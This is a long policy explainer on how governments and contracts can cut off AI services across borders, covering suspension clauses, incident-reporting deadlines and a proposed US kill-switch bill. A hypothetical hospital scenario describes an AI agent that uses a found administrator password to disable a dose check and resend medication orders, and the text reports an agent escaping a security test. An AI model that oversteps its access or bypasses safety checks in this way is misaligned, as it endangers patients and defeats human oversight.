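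American companies can face the reverse of the German hospital's problem. Suppose a French judge orders Anthropic to produce a suspect's conversations. If Anthropic counts as a provider under the American statute, US law generally forbids it to give the contents to France, because the EU has no CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Anthropic could raise this conflict under the Regulation, but a French court would decide whether to uphold the order. If the court upheld it, Anthropic could face a European fine for obeying US law, much as AWS could for obeying a US warrant.

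### What is known about disclosures from Europe

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's head of public and legal affairs, about the data of French citizens that Microsoft held for public bodies. Asked whether he could guarantee under oath that it would never go to the American government without the French authorities' consent, Carniaux said no, but added that this had never happened. Any American provider would have had to say no, but many European politicians have quoted that part of his answer as a damaging admission.

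The second part is harder to check and shouldn't be applied to other customers. According to Chavez, Microsoft's report for the second half of 2025 discloses that the company handed over a European business customer's content. AWS said in 2025 that it had given the US government no business or government content stored outside the United States since it began counting such cases in 2020. Both statements suggest that these disclosures are rare, but they don't establish whether that is true for intelligence demands, which companies may report only in broad ranges and after a delay.

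There is even less public information about orders for AI service records, because companies' published totals rarely separate orders about chatbots from orders about email accounts.

### The ChatGPT logs and the New York Times

The largest known demand for AI conversations came from The New York Times, which sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023. The newspaper argued that ChatGPT's logs would show users obtaining its articles. OpenAI was deleting some of those logs because it normally removed a conversation within 30 days after a user deleted it. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

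The order applied to consumers worldwide and to business customers using OpenAI's API, but not to ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero retention. Wang made no exception for Europeans. The order expressly included data that OpenAI might have to delete under "numerous privacy laws and regulations", which would include the GDPR's right to erasure. OpenAI told users who asked about European law that it had to comply with the order while challenging it. A person in Lyon who deleted a conversation about a medical problem that summer therefore could not make OpenAI erase it, even though they had no part in the lawsuit.

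A district judge upheld the order in June. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025 after the two sides reached an agreement, but it had to keep much of what it had already saved. Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper's side a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

The order in this case came from the ordinary duty of a party in an American lawsuit to keep and produce evidence, not from the CLOUD Act. It made a company keep conversations that did not yet exist when the judge signed it, which a prosecutor's preservation letter can't do. A promise to delete conversations after 30 days did not protect customers from this, but customers with zero retention had no stored conversations to preserve.

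## What do contracts say about suspension, and do they survive a government order?

A customer can't make its supplier break the law to keep a promise, and the hospital's suppliers promise little anyway. AWS and Anthropic both reserve the right to stop serving a customer when the law requires it, and for several other reasons. Some governments have negotiated better terms, but these mostly give them more time before service stops.

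### What AWS, Anthropic and OpenAI may do

The AWS (2026) customer agreement, last updated on 1 June, lets AWS suspend a customer as soon as it gives notice. The grounds include a security risk, a serious breach of the agreement, and any use that could expose AWS or somebody else to liability. AWS can also end the contract immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", so it doesn't need a government order. On 12 June officials spent hours asking Anthropic to pull Fable 5 before they sent a letter. If they had instead asked AWS to cut off one of its customers, the agreement would have let AWS end that customer's contract without waiting for anything in writing.

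Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to customers who buy directly from Anthropic. A German customer signs with the company's Irish subsidiary, under Irish law, and takes disputes to an arbitrator in Dublin. The customer has a European company to complain to, but that company can't keep a model running if its American parent withdraws it.

Anthropic may suspend service if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits the service, that the customer has broken the rules, or that the service is at risk or under attack. It may also suspend service if serving the customer would become materially more expensive. If a government demanded nationality checks, Anthropic might decide that they cost too much and suspend foreign customers on that ground instead.

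OpenAI's agreement of May 2025 gave it fewer grounds for suspending service: a legal requirement, a violation by the customer, or a security emergency. OpenAI also promised to make reasonable efforts to keep an emergency suspension narrow and to restore access afterwards. A newer version is dated 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas's summary lists similar grounds but leaves out the promise to keep suspensions narrow. A language model wrote the summary, so a customer should check the agreement itself.

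| | AWS | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a suspension | Takes effect on notice | Reasonable efforts to give written notice | Reasonable efforts to warn beforehand, but none if necessary |
| Ending the contract without a reason | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice | No such right |
| Ending the contract for legal reasons | Immediately, also at a government's request | Immediately, if it reasonably believes the law prohibits the service | No separate right, but it may suspend |
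| What the customer gets for a suspension | No service credits, and it still owes its fees | Nothing | Nothing specified |
| Usual limit on damages | Fees for the affected services over 12 months | Fees over 12 months | Fees over 12 months |

In October 2026, Anthropic's terms were still dated 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *Unilateral Suspension Right*, so the company had not rewritten them after the Fable 5 shutdown.

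A hospital that had paid €20,000 for a year's letters could normally recover €20,000 at most, and Anthropic's suspension clause rules out even that. The hospital couldn't recover the cost of a replacement model. AWS lifts its liability limit for EU customers in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but a company that obeys its own government is very unlikely to be guilty of either. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) state that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, which would help OpenAI if a patient came to harm after a hospital lost the model.

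### Orders addressed to somebody else

A force majeure clause excuses a party that fails to perform because of events outside its control. AWS's version includes "acts or orders of government". A clause like this protects a company from claims after it has stopped a service on a government's orders.

Customers can still argue about how much an order required. In June, an American customer could have argued that the government had barred only foreigners and that Anthropic chose to shut out everyone else. Anthropic would have answered that it couldn't tell foreigners from Americans, and could have added that its terms let it end the contract with 30 days' notice. Legion LegalTech, which claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, sued the government. A claim against Anthropic would have been weak under the standard terms.

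AWS withdrew the model at Anthropic's request, so it couldn't simply say that it had obeyed an order. AWS normally gives 12 months' notice before discontinuing a "material functionality" of a service. One of Bedrock's many models may not qualify, and the promise has exceptions for emergencies and for compliance with the law. AWS may also end a contract immediately if a partner whose technology it uses leaves or demands changes. A customer who complained about the June cutoff would have had to show that the model was a material functionality and that neither the exceptions nor the termination right applied.

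Lawyers call it a "flow-down" when a company passes its duties under one contract into the next. Anthropic's contracts with AWS and Google aren't public, but they presumably require the cloud companies to enforce Anthropic's usage rules and to withdraw a model on request. A cutoff can also start with the cloud company, because Anthropic rents servers and may suspend its own customers if a vendor suspends Anthropic. An order to a server company in Virginia could therefore stop service to a customer in Munich who is not named in the order.

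The hospital may not know which contracts apply to it. AWS warns that third-party products can come with separate terms. Under Anthropic's (2024) terms for Google's Vertex AI, customers who used Claude through Google had a contract with Anthropic itself. If the hospital buys a finished letter-writing product, it also has a contract with the company that sells it. Forrester's *Total Recall* advises businesses to find out which models their suppliers' products contain and whether the suppliers have tested replacements.

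In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model on its own service, and AWS's policy for Bedrock was to give at least six months. Either period gives a hospital time to test the replacement model on old cases. But these periods apply only to planned retirements, and a suspension can take effect the same evening.

### Exit rights and escrow

A customer that can leave quickly needs fewer promises from its supplier. OpenAI lets customers leave if an update materially reduces what the service can do, but they must decide within five business days and then give 30 days' notice. Leaving can also be expensive, since under the May 2025 agreement any unpaid minimum commitment fell due when the contract ended, unless the customer had ended it for cause.

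After an ordinary termination, AWS leaves a customer's data in place for 30 days so the customer can retrieve it. It makes no such promise when it ends the contract because of a government request or a partner's departure. For a hospital that also keeps its patient files with AWS, losing access to those files could do more harm than losing the model.

The EU's Data Act gives cloud customers a stronger right. They can switch to another provider with at most two months' notice. The old provider normally has 30 days to help them move and must keep the service running during that time. This helps a hospital that leaves for fear of a cutoff, but does little for one that has already lost the service. The hospital can take its prompts, settings and letters with it, but not Claude's weights.

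Software customers have long used escrow to protect themselves against a supplier's collapse. An independent agent keeps a copy of the source code and hands it over after an agreed event, such as bankruptcy, so that the customer can maintain the program without the supplier. A developer could deposit a model's weights in the same way. To use them, the customer would also need the software that serves the model, a licence to run it, servers with suitable chips and engineers to operate them.

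Developers have good reasons to refuse. Weights are among their most valuable possessions, and thieves could steal any extra copy. Export controls are another obstacle. An agent in the United States would be exporting the weights if it handed them to a German hospital. If the agent were in Switzerland, US export rules would still cover the copy, and an order could forbid Anthropic to approve its release.

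Escrow therefore protects the hospital better against Anthropic's insolvency than against a dispute between governments. The hospital lacks that protection now, because Anthropic has promised to keep its old weights only while the company exists. But a hospital that wants a copy it can rely on would do better to download an open-weight model now than to wait for an escrow agent to release Claude.

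### Three Microsoft cutoffs in 2025

The three best-known disputes about an American provider cutting off a foreign customer all involved Microsoft, and only one involved AI services. In each, the law left the company some choice.

The US sanctions of February 2025 barred American companies from serving Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, but did not cover the court itself. Microsoft told Danish media that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Its president, Brad Smith, said much the same to journalists, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Neither statement established who had disconnected Khan's account.

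Hugh Milward, a senior legal and external affairs executive at Microsoft, testified before the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee on 10 February 2026 (*Oral evidence*, 2026). He said that the court, "not Microsoft", had made the decision, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. Microsoft later corrected this testimony.

If Microsoft warned the court that it might lose the whole service, as later reporting indicated, the court hardly had a free choice. The sanctions restricted only the services that one person could receive, so the threat to everyone else's email came from Microsoft's judgement of how much legal risk to accept. That judgement could apparently change, since Microsoft said it did not suspend the accounts of four of the court's judges when the United States sanctioned them in June 2025.

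Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner about 49% owned by Russia's Rosneft, lost its Microsoft services because of European sanctions. The EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and within days its employees could no longer use Outlook or Teams. EU sanctions bind companies formed in the EU and anyone doing business there, so they applied to Microsoft's Irish subsidiary and probably to services run from European data centres. Whether they bound Microsoft's American or Indian companies is much less clear. Nayara argued that neither US nor Indian law required the suspension.

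Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services within two days. Microsoft had also been discussing the matter with the European Commission. No judge decided whether EU law had required the cutoff, but Microsoft reversed it while Nayara was still on the list, which suggests the company had at first done more than the law required.

No government ordered the third cutoff. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that its cloud and AI technologies had been used to harm people in Gaza. In August the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud, and the company opened another review. In September Microsoft said it had found evidence for parts of the report, and it disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's cloud storage and AI services.

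Microsoft relied on its standard terms, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft says its reviewers used the company's own accounts, emails and other business records and never opened the ministry's content. A provider can therefore enforce its contract without reading a customer's prompts, though it may need press reports to know where to look. The unit had reportedly moved the recordings out of Microsoft's cloud before the cutoff, soon after the Guardian's article appeared.

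Many people will approve of this decision, but the same kind of clause would let a provider stop serving a customer for reasons those people like less. Chavez notes that SpaceX limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite network without an order from the US government.

Courts occasionally hold a supplier to its contract despite a foreign government's sanctions. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland ended its phone and internet contracts with the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank under US sanctions. The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with certain US sanctions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a termination that breaks this law can be void, unless voiding it would have disproportionate consequences for the company.

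The hospital could expect little help from that ruling. The blocking statute covers only the foreign laws on its list, chiefly US sanctions on Cuba and Iran, and the export rules behind the June letter were not on it. Telekom also ran its own network in Germany, so it could obey the court. If Anthropic, acting from California, had withdrawn Claude, a German judge could award damages but could not restore access to the model.

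### What American companies have promised Europe

Smith promised in April 2025 that Microsoft would use every legal means, including lawsuits, to contest any government's order to suspend its European cloud operations. According to *Europe wants more than promises from American tech* (Lascano Tribin, 2026), the company has since made this promise binding in contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. Lascano Tribin works for Edelman, a public relations firm, and presents the pledge as a useful example for other companies. A private hospital doesn't have such a contract, so it probably couldn't sue Microsoft for breaking the promise.

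Microsoft has promised to challenge a government order in court, but it would normally have to comply during the case unless a judge paused the order. Judges can do this within days in urgent cases, but Anthropic's users lost Fable 5 within hours.

If Microsoft lost in court, European partners could continue the service using a backup copy of its code that it keeps in Switzerland. They would need data centres, experienced engineers and permission from the customers. The copy would also become outdated, and without Microsoft's help the partners would have to find and fix new security flaws themselves in some of the world's largest and most complicated software.

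The pledge offers much less protection for AI models. It concerns cloud operations and Microsoft's code, and neither Chavez nor Lascano Tribin mentions model weights among the Swiss copies. The pledge also doesn't bind Anthropic, which operates Claude on Foundry. The order of June 2026 probably fell outside the pledge because it restricted two of Anthropic's models, not Microsoft's European cloud.

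AWS has focused on who runs the service. It opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg in January 2026, under separate management. EU residents operate it, and AWS plans to move to EU citizens only, according to Chavez. AWS designed the cloud to keep working if it is cut off from the rest of AWS, and European staff can use a copy of the source code in an emergency.

This would make a sudden cutoff harder. An engineer in Seattle shouldn't be able to remove a model from this cloud the way AWS revoked Fable 5 across its ordinary regions. The American parent would have to instruct its German company, whose managers could ask lawyers whether they may refuse. But Amazon owns that company and can replace the managers. The cloud could protect a model only if AWS had installed the weights there, and AWS would still need Anthropic's licence to use them.

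Google offers several degrees of separation. In the lightest version, Google runs the service itself and adds software controls. In another, a local partner operates Google's technology. In France, that partner is S3NS, which the defence company Thales controls. In April 2026, a consortium that uses S3NS won one of four contracts, together worth up to €180 million, under the European Commission's programme for buying sovereign cloud services. Lascano Tribin notes that the other three winners, which built around European technology, received a higher sovereignty rating.

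S3NS's staff could keep the machines running for a time after an American order, but they depend on Google for updates. The most isolated version is air-gapped, and it is the clearest case of a product that covers AI, because Google has offered its Gemini models for such installations since 2025. Like any model in a closed network, the installed copy would keep working during a dispute unless its licence or decryption keys needed renewal from outside. The customer's engineers might still run out of replacement parts.

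All these products can slow a cutoff, make it more visible and give a European partner grounds to challenge it. But a sanctions order overrides any contract to the contrary, as Chavez writes, and no company can promise that its government won't issue one. A provider also can't guarantee new versions, updates or American chips if the US government forbids it to supply them. A hospital that buys a sovereign cloud product for its AI model should ask which models' weights the product includes and how long each model would run if the American company stopped providing support.

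### A shutdown clause for the hospital

The hospital can still use a contract to prepare for the hours and weeks after a cutoff. A workable clause would settle the following matters.

| Term | What the clause would name |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Separate triggers for a government order, a dangerous fault in the model, a stolen key and the developer's withdrawal of the model |
| Decision-maker | At the supplier, a named manager on call at any hour; at the hospital, a duty doctor who may stop the letters at once without penalty |
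| Notice | A phone call and an email before the cutoff if the law allows, and within an hour afterwards if it doesn't; a distinct error message in the software |
| Fallback model | A named second model from another developer, which the hospital tests every three months, and letter templates that work without AI |
| Log preservation | Prompts, answers and model versions from the previous 30 days, which the hospital can retrieve for at least 30 days after any kind of termination |
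| Restart | A test on 100 earlier cases, and written approval from a named senior doctor |

The triggers need different responses. If a thief has stolen the hospital's key, the supplier should cancel it and issue another so the doctors can keep using the model. If the letters leave out medication doses, the hospital needs a rollback or a pause. Only an order against the model or its developer makes the fallback model essential. The supplier should have to say which trigger applies, so that it can't present its own decision as a legal duty.

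Forrester warns that the law may forbid a supplier to announce a suspension, so the hospital's software should be able to detect a cutoff without notice. On Bedrock, a blocked request to a model with classifiers can look like a successful one, so the contract should specify the error message.

The choice of fallback depends on which cutoff the hospital fears. An OpenAI model would protect it against an order that named only Anthropic's models. But if the US government put the hospital's owner under sanctions, every American supplier would have to stop at once. A smaller open-weight model on the hospital's own computers would keep working in both cases, though its letters might need more correction. Forrester argues that replacing an American supplier with a European or Chinese one only moves the risk, and recommends tested alternatives instead.

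A test before restarting is worth doing even if the supplier has restored the same model. Fable 5 came back in July with a new classifier that refused more harmless requests, and without a test, a hospital might discover such a change only when a doctor can't get a letter. Staff should also check what the model wrote in the last hours before the cutoff, because some letters may be unfinished.

AWS is unlikely to rewrite its standard agreement for one hospital. A large hospital group has a better chance, and a German company that sells letter-writing software might accept the clause for its own product. The hospital can arrange the fallback, the templates and most of the logs without anyone's consent. For the terms that do need a supplier's consent, it could start by asking that fees and minimum payments stop on the day of a cutoff. This would cost a supplier little, and under AWS's current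 terms the customer still has to pay.

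## Who must act, and how fast, when an incident crosses borders?

In the first hours of an incident, the hospital and its contractors have to contain the damage, because they are usually the only ones who know about it. The developer and the regulators get involved later. Several laws set deadlines for reporting an incident to the authorities, but none appears to require anyone to warn another country before shutting a model down.

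### A Saturday at the hospital

Suppose the German hospital also uses Opus 5 as an agent. After a doctor approves a discharge letter, the agent sends the patient's medication list to a company in Austria, which sorts the tablets into boxes by day. On the night of the incident, AWS happens to run the agent's requests in Stockholm.

At 01:40 on Saturday, the packing company's software rejects a batch because several doses look too high. The agent has misread a decimal point. It should leave the batch for a pharmacist, but instead it finds an administrator's password in a shared folder, switches off the dose check and sends the batch again. By six o'clock the machines have filled 60 boxes, and a van has delivered 20 of them.

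At 06:50 a pharmacist in Austria opens one of the remaining boxes, sees ten times the usual dose of a heart drug and phones the hospital. Neither American company has noticed anything. AWS can scan Bedrock traffic for abuse, but logging in and resending a batch looks like ordinary office work. Anthropic can't see the traffic, and it is still Friday evening in San Francisco.

The hospital can stop its own agent without either company's help. By 07:10 the IT technician on call has cancelled the agent's key and the nightly job that starts it. The packing company has to change the password, turn the dose check back on and collect the boxes. Somebody also has to phone the 20 patients, because stopping the model does nothing about tablets that have already been delivered. One patient, in Salzburg, has taken the morning dose and needs an ambulance.

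The hospital would need AWS if nobody answered the technician's phone, or if other hospitals had the same problem. AWS could then suspend the hospital's account or withdraw the model. Only Anthropic can retrain the model to stop it bypassing such checks.

The data protection authority could forbid the hospital from using the agent, and the US Commerce Department could try to stop it with another export letter. The European Commission could ask Anthropic to restrict the model, but one hospital's accident probably isn't a systemic risk. All three would probably hear about the incident only after the technician had ended it.

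### The first reports

The hospital's deadlines run from the pharmacist's call. Under the GDPR, an unauthorised change to patient data is a data breach, so the hospital normally has 72 hours, until 06:50 on Tuesday, to notify its data protection authority. It must also tell patients without undue delay if the risk to them is high, as it is here.

The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires the organizations it covers, including most hospitals, to give a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. An authority that learns of an incident affecting two member states should inform the other state. German officials would therefore contact Austria, though the packing company may already have told the authorities there.

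Anthropic's deadline starts later. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice that Anthropic has signed, sets fixed deadlines that start when the developer learns its model was involved. If the hospital tells AWS on Monday and AWS tells Anthropic on Wednesday, Anthropic's five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach start on Wednesday.

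AWS runs the model and might learn of the incident first, but the code requires the developer to report it. To help developers learn of incidents, the code requires them to tell users how to report incidents to them and to check police reports, news and social media. A developer could still miss an incident on another company's cloud if it draws little attention.

The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems. The Commission's draft guidance on that duty does not cover reports about the models themselves, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. The high-risk rules won't apply before December 2027, so they would add little to this case.

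### Deleting data and stopping care

Investigators will need the incorrect medication lists, though the hospital may at first want to delete them. They will also want to see what the agent read, which password it used and what it changed. AWS may have no copy of these records, because its 30-day retention rule doesn't cover Opus 5. If the hospital's own logs are deleted automatically after a day, the evidence will be gone by Sunday. The technician should therefore turn off automatic deletion as soon as the agent has stopped.

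The GDPR lets the hospital refuse a patient's request to erase data while it needs the data for a legal claim or a legal duty. The hospital can keep a sealed copy of the logs, limit who may open that copy, and correct the lists that doctors use.

Anthropic can also report the incident without sending patient files to EU regulators. Its initial report has to describe the harm, the chain of events and Anthropic's response. The analysis of the model's inputs and outputs can follow, and Anthropic must redact any information that other EU laws protect. It must send updates at least every four weeks, submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, and keep its documentation for five years.

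Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that it "remains to be seen" whether this will hold in practice. When a patient in Salzburg has been injured, lawyers at all the companies will probably argue over the report's wording.

A shutdown can also disrupt other patients' care. If 25 people are due to go home that weekend, their family doctors still need letters. The hospital could let the model draft letters while blocking it from sending anything, but a model that misreads decimal points could repeat the mistake in a letter. Using templates and having a pharmacist check each dose would be safer, even if some patients go home a day late.

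The decision is harder for an authority that can stop the model everywhere. Hundreds of other hospitals might be using it without trouble, and a sudden stop could leave their agents' work half finished, with only some medication lists updated. Unless the same fault has appeared elsewhere, the authority would do better to stop this one agent and warn the other hospitals.

### Four sets of deadlines

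California's SB 53 is in force, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the AI Kill Switch Act is only a bill. All three, like the EU code, concern advanced models, but reports under them go to different authorities.

| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | Sharing abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Possible with foreign regulators that have a confidentiality arrangement with the EU |
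| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an appropriate authority | The law lists only state bodies and the federal government |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An office in the Department of Financial Services; in urgent cases, an appropriate authority | Reports are confidential |
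| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | 15 days | The secretary of homeland security | The draft doesn't mention foreign governments |

California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, according to a copy of the statute on CounselStack. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident has occurred, according to PolicyRisk. The legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's shorter deadline a marked departure from California's law.

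Anthropic might not have to report the Salzburg case in either state. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury. Anthropic could argue that it hadn't lost control, because the agent was doing its assigned job, though badly, with a password that someone had left unsecured. Reporting under the EU code would be much harder to avoid, because the code covers serious harm to health even if nobody lost control.

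If Anthropic did report to California, the state could pass the report to the federal government, which could then tell Germany. But the California statute doesn't require anyone to pass it on. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes sharing New York's reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. The proposal would help other American states, but it isn't designed to alert a hospital in Germany.

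California's 24-hour rule comes closest to a duty to warn people abroad. The developer must tell an appropriate authority "with jurisdiction", and the wording doesn't limit this to American authorities. If boxes with dangerous doses were still on their way to patients in Salzburg, Anthropic could reasonably conclude that it had to call the Austrian police. No court is known to have tested that reading.

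New York is preparing to enforce its law. In November its new digital office opened registration for large developers, and the attorney general set up an AI unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Congress could still override both states' deadlines. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from imposing new incident-reporting duties, although a sponsor has since proposed keeping stricter state laws.

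### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

In June the US government used export law against Anthropic because it had no law written for shutting down a dangerous model. The AI Kill Switch Act would create one. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a draft dated ten days earlier, has the same thresholds and penalties as later reports on the bill.

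The draft covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company falls under the draft if it operates such a system, offers it to others and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. This could include AWS as well as Anthropic, because AWS operates Anthropic's models on Bedrock.

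Read literally, the revenue test would have exempted Fable 5 in June, because the model was released that month and had earned nothing in 2025. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Homeland Security agency that would run the scheme, could close this gap for new models when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days and then every year.

Four kinds of event count as a covered incident:

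- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

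The hospital's agent injured one person, far fewer than the second category requires. But the draft's examples of lost control include changing safety restrictions without permission, which fits what happened to the dose check fairly well. The lost-control category has no minimum harm, and the harm doesn't have to happen in the United States. An accident involving a German hospital and an Austrian patient could therefore justify an American order.

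Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. CISA would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. It wouldn't have to adopt them, so the final rules might not require companies to be able to return to an earlier version of a model.

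The secretary of homeland security could issue an order after deciding that a covered incident had occurred, but would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. CISA must weigh the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the general rules, but the section on emergency orders doesn't repeat this requirement.

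The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and usage records, and notify operators and users as far as practicable. CISA would check that it had complied. If the usage records contained German patients' notes, AWS could face the same conflict with European privacy law that OpenAI faced over its ChatGPT logs.

A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The draft gives customers neither of these rights, so the hospital would have to persuade AWS or Anthropic to object.

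The draft also sets no expiry date for orders. Rasser, who supports a narrow emergency power, wants strict time limits and would let orders lapse if the government missed its deadlines for producing validated findings. Such limits would protect customers better than a right of appeal that only the supplier can use.

A company that broke the rules could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The government would first have to give it notice and a chance for a hearing. Minor violations that the company corrects within 30 days of discovery wouldn't be penalized.

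### Copies on servers abroad

The draft doesn't specify whether an order to shut down a system would cover copies in other countries. The government would surely argue that it would. A company might resist on the ground that American courts presume a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. But an engineer in Seattle can shut down a copy running in Stockholm, and a judge could easily treat an order about that engineer's work as a domestic application of the statute.

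Anthropic would have a more practical problem, because it can't stop inference on Bedrock. The draft requires a company to be able to stop a covered technology "of such covered entity". That phrase might cover every copy of a model that Anthropic owns, or only the copies it runs. On the broader reading, Anthropic would need a way to stop the copies AWS runs, and perhaps those in foreign customers' closed networks. Those customers would then lose much of their protection against a remote shutdown.

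CISA could investigate outside the United States "consistent with applicable law". The draft doesn't explain that phrase, but it probably includes the host country's law. CISA's inspectors would need Sweden's consent to enter AWS's data centre in Stockholm, but they could subpoena AWS in the United States for its records.

The draft does not require the secretary to consult a host government, warn a user country or consider patients abroad. The hospital might receive a notice from AWS or Anthropic, but either company could lawfully send it after the letters had stopped.

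### The July incident and the case for the bill

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agent had escaped a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face. The agent combined a GPT model with one that OpenAI had not yet released, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and promised stronger protections for future tests.

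The bill might not have covered the breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a structured test, which the bill excludes, and that OpenAI hadn't offered the unreleased model to anybody. The government could respond to the first point that the draft defines red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's systems were not part of one. But the draft also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it, and the government would still have to deal with the fact that the model was unreleased.

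Lieu also presents the bill as a remedy for the June order, when the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The bill would give officials a clearer legal basis in some future cases, but it fits the June case poorly. A user who tricks a model into finding software flaws hasn't obviously caused a loss of control, and the secretary can't issue an order merely because an incident might happen.

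Supporters of Rep. Ted Lieu's "AI Kill Switch" bill argue that no law guarantees that developers can stop their most powerful systems. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86% of voters favoured such a guarantee. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that customers will trust systems that somebody can stop, and compares the bill to brakes that let a car go faster. In an August interview on CNBC, Lieu said the bill wouldn't slow innovation because it doesn't restrict how companies build models, and that as written it wouldn't affect open-weight models (the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)).

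Bill Gates thinks the debate shows how little some participants know about the technology. He said that AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist shutdown, and that lawmakers should require monitoring instead (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Saturday's incident at the hospital partly supports him, since the technician stopped the agent in 20 minutes, but only after it had gone unnoticed for five hours. Unlike monitoring, though, the bill settles who may order an unwilling company to stop a model.

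By late November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it lapses, he will be in a good position to reintroduce it, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and will hold the majority.

The Senate has been less enthusiastic. On 16 September, the Republican John Kennedy tried to pass a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, without a formal vote. His fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it, according to Touchberry (2026) in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*. Anadolu's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi* reports that Paul argued Congress could kill innovation by acting before anyone understood the technology. A day earlier, senators from both parties had told the Associated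 Press that they expected no AI bill to move soon, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

### Must anyone warn another country?

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious AI incidents when they signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Call sets no deadlines, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

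The Call gives Anthropic a reason to tell other signatories about the hospital's agent, but it sets no deadline for doing so. It also concerns incidents, and a government that shuts down a model may see its order as the solution to an incident rather than as an incident itself. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a non-binding appeal for countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

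Rasser would have governments recognize each other's security evaluations, starting with a network of ten that already work together on measuring advanced AI. The hospital would also need something more basic, such as an official in Germany whom the Americans would phone at night.

In 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster, countries adopted a convention that requires a state to promptly notify others of a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across borders. AI has no comparable treaty. No binding rule appears to require a government or company to warn a host or user country before shutting down a model, either.

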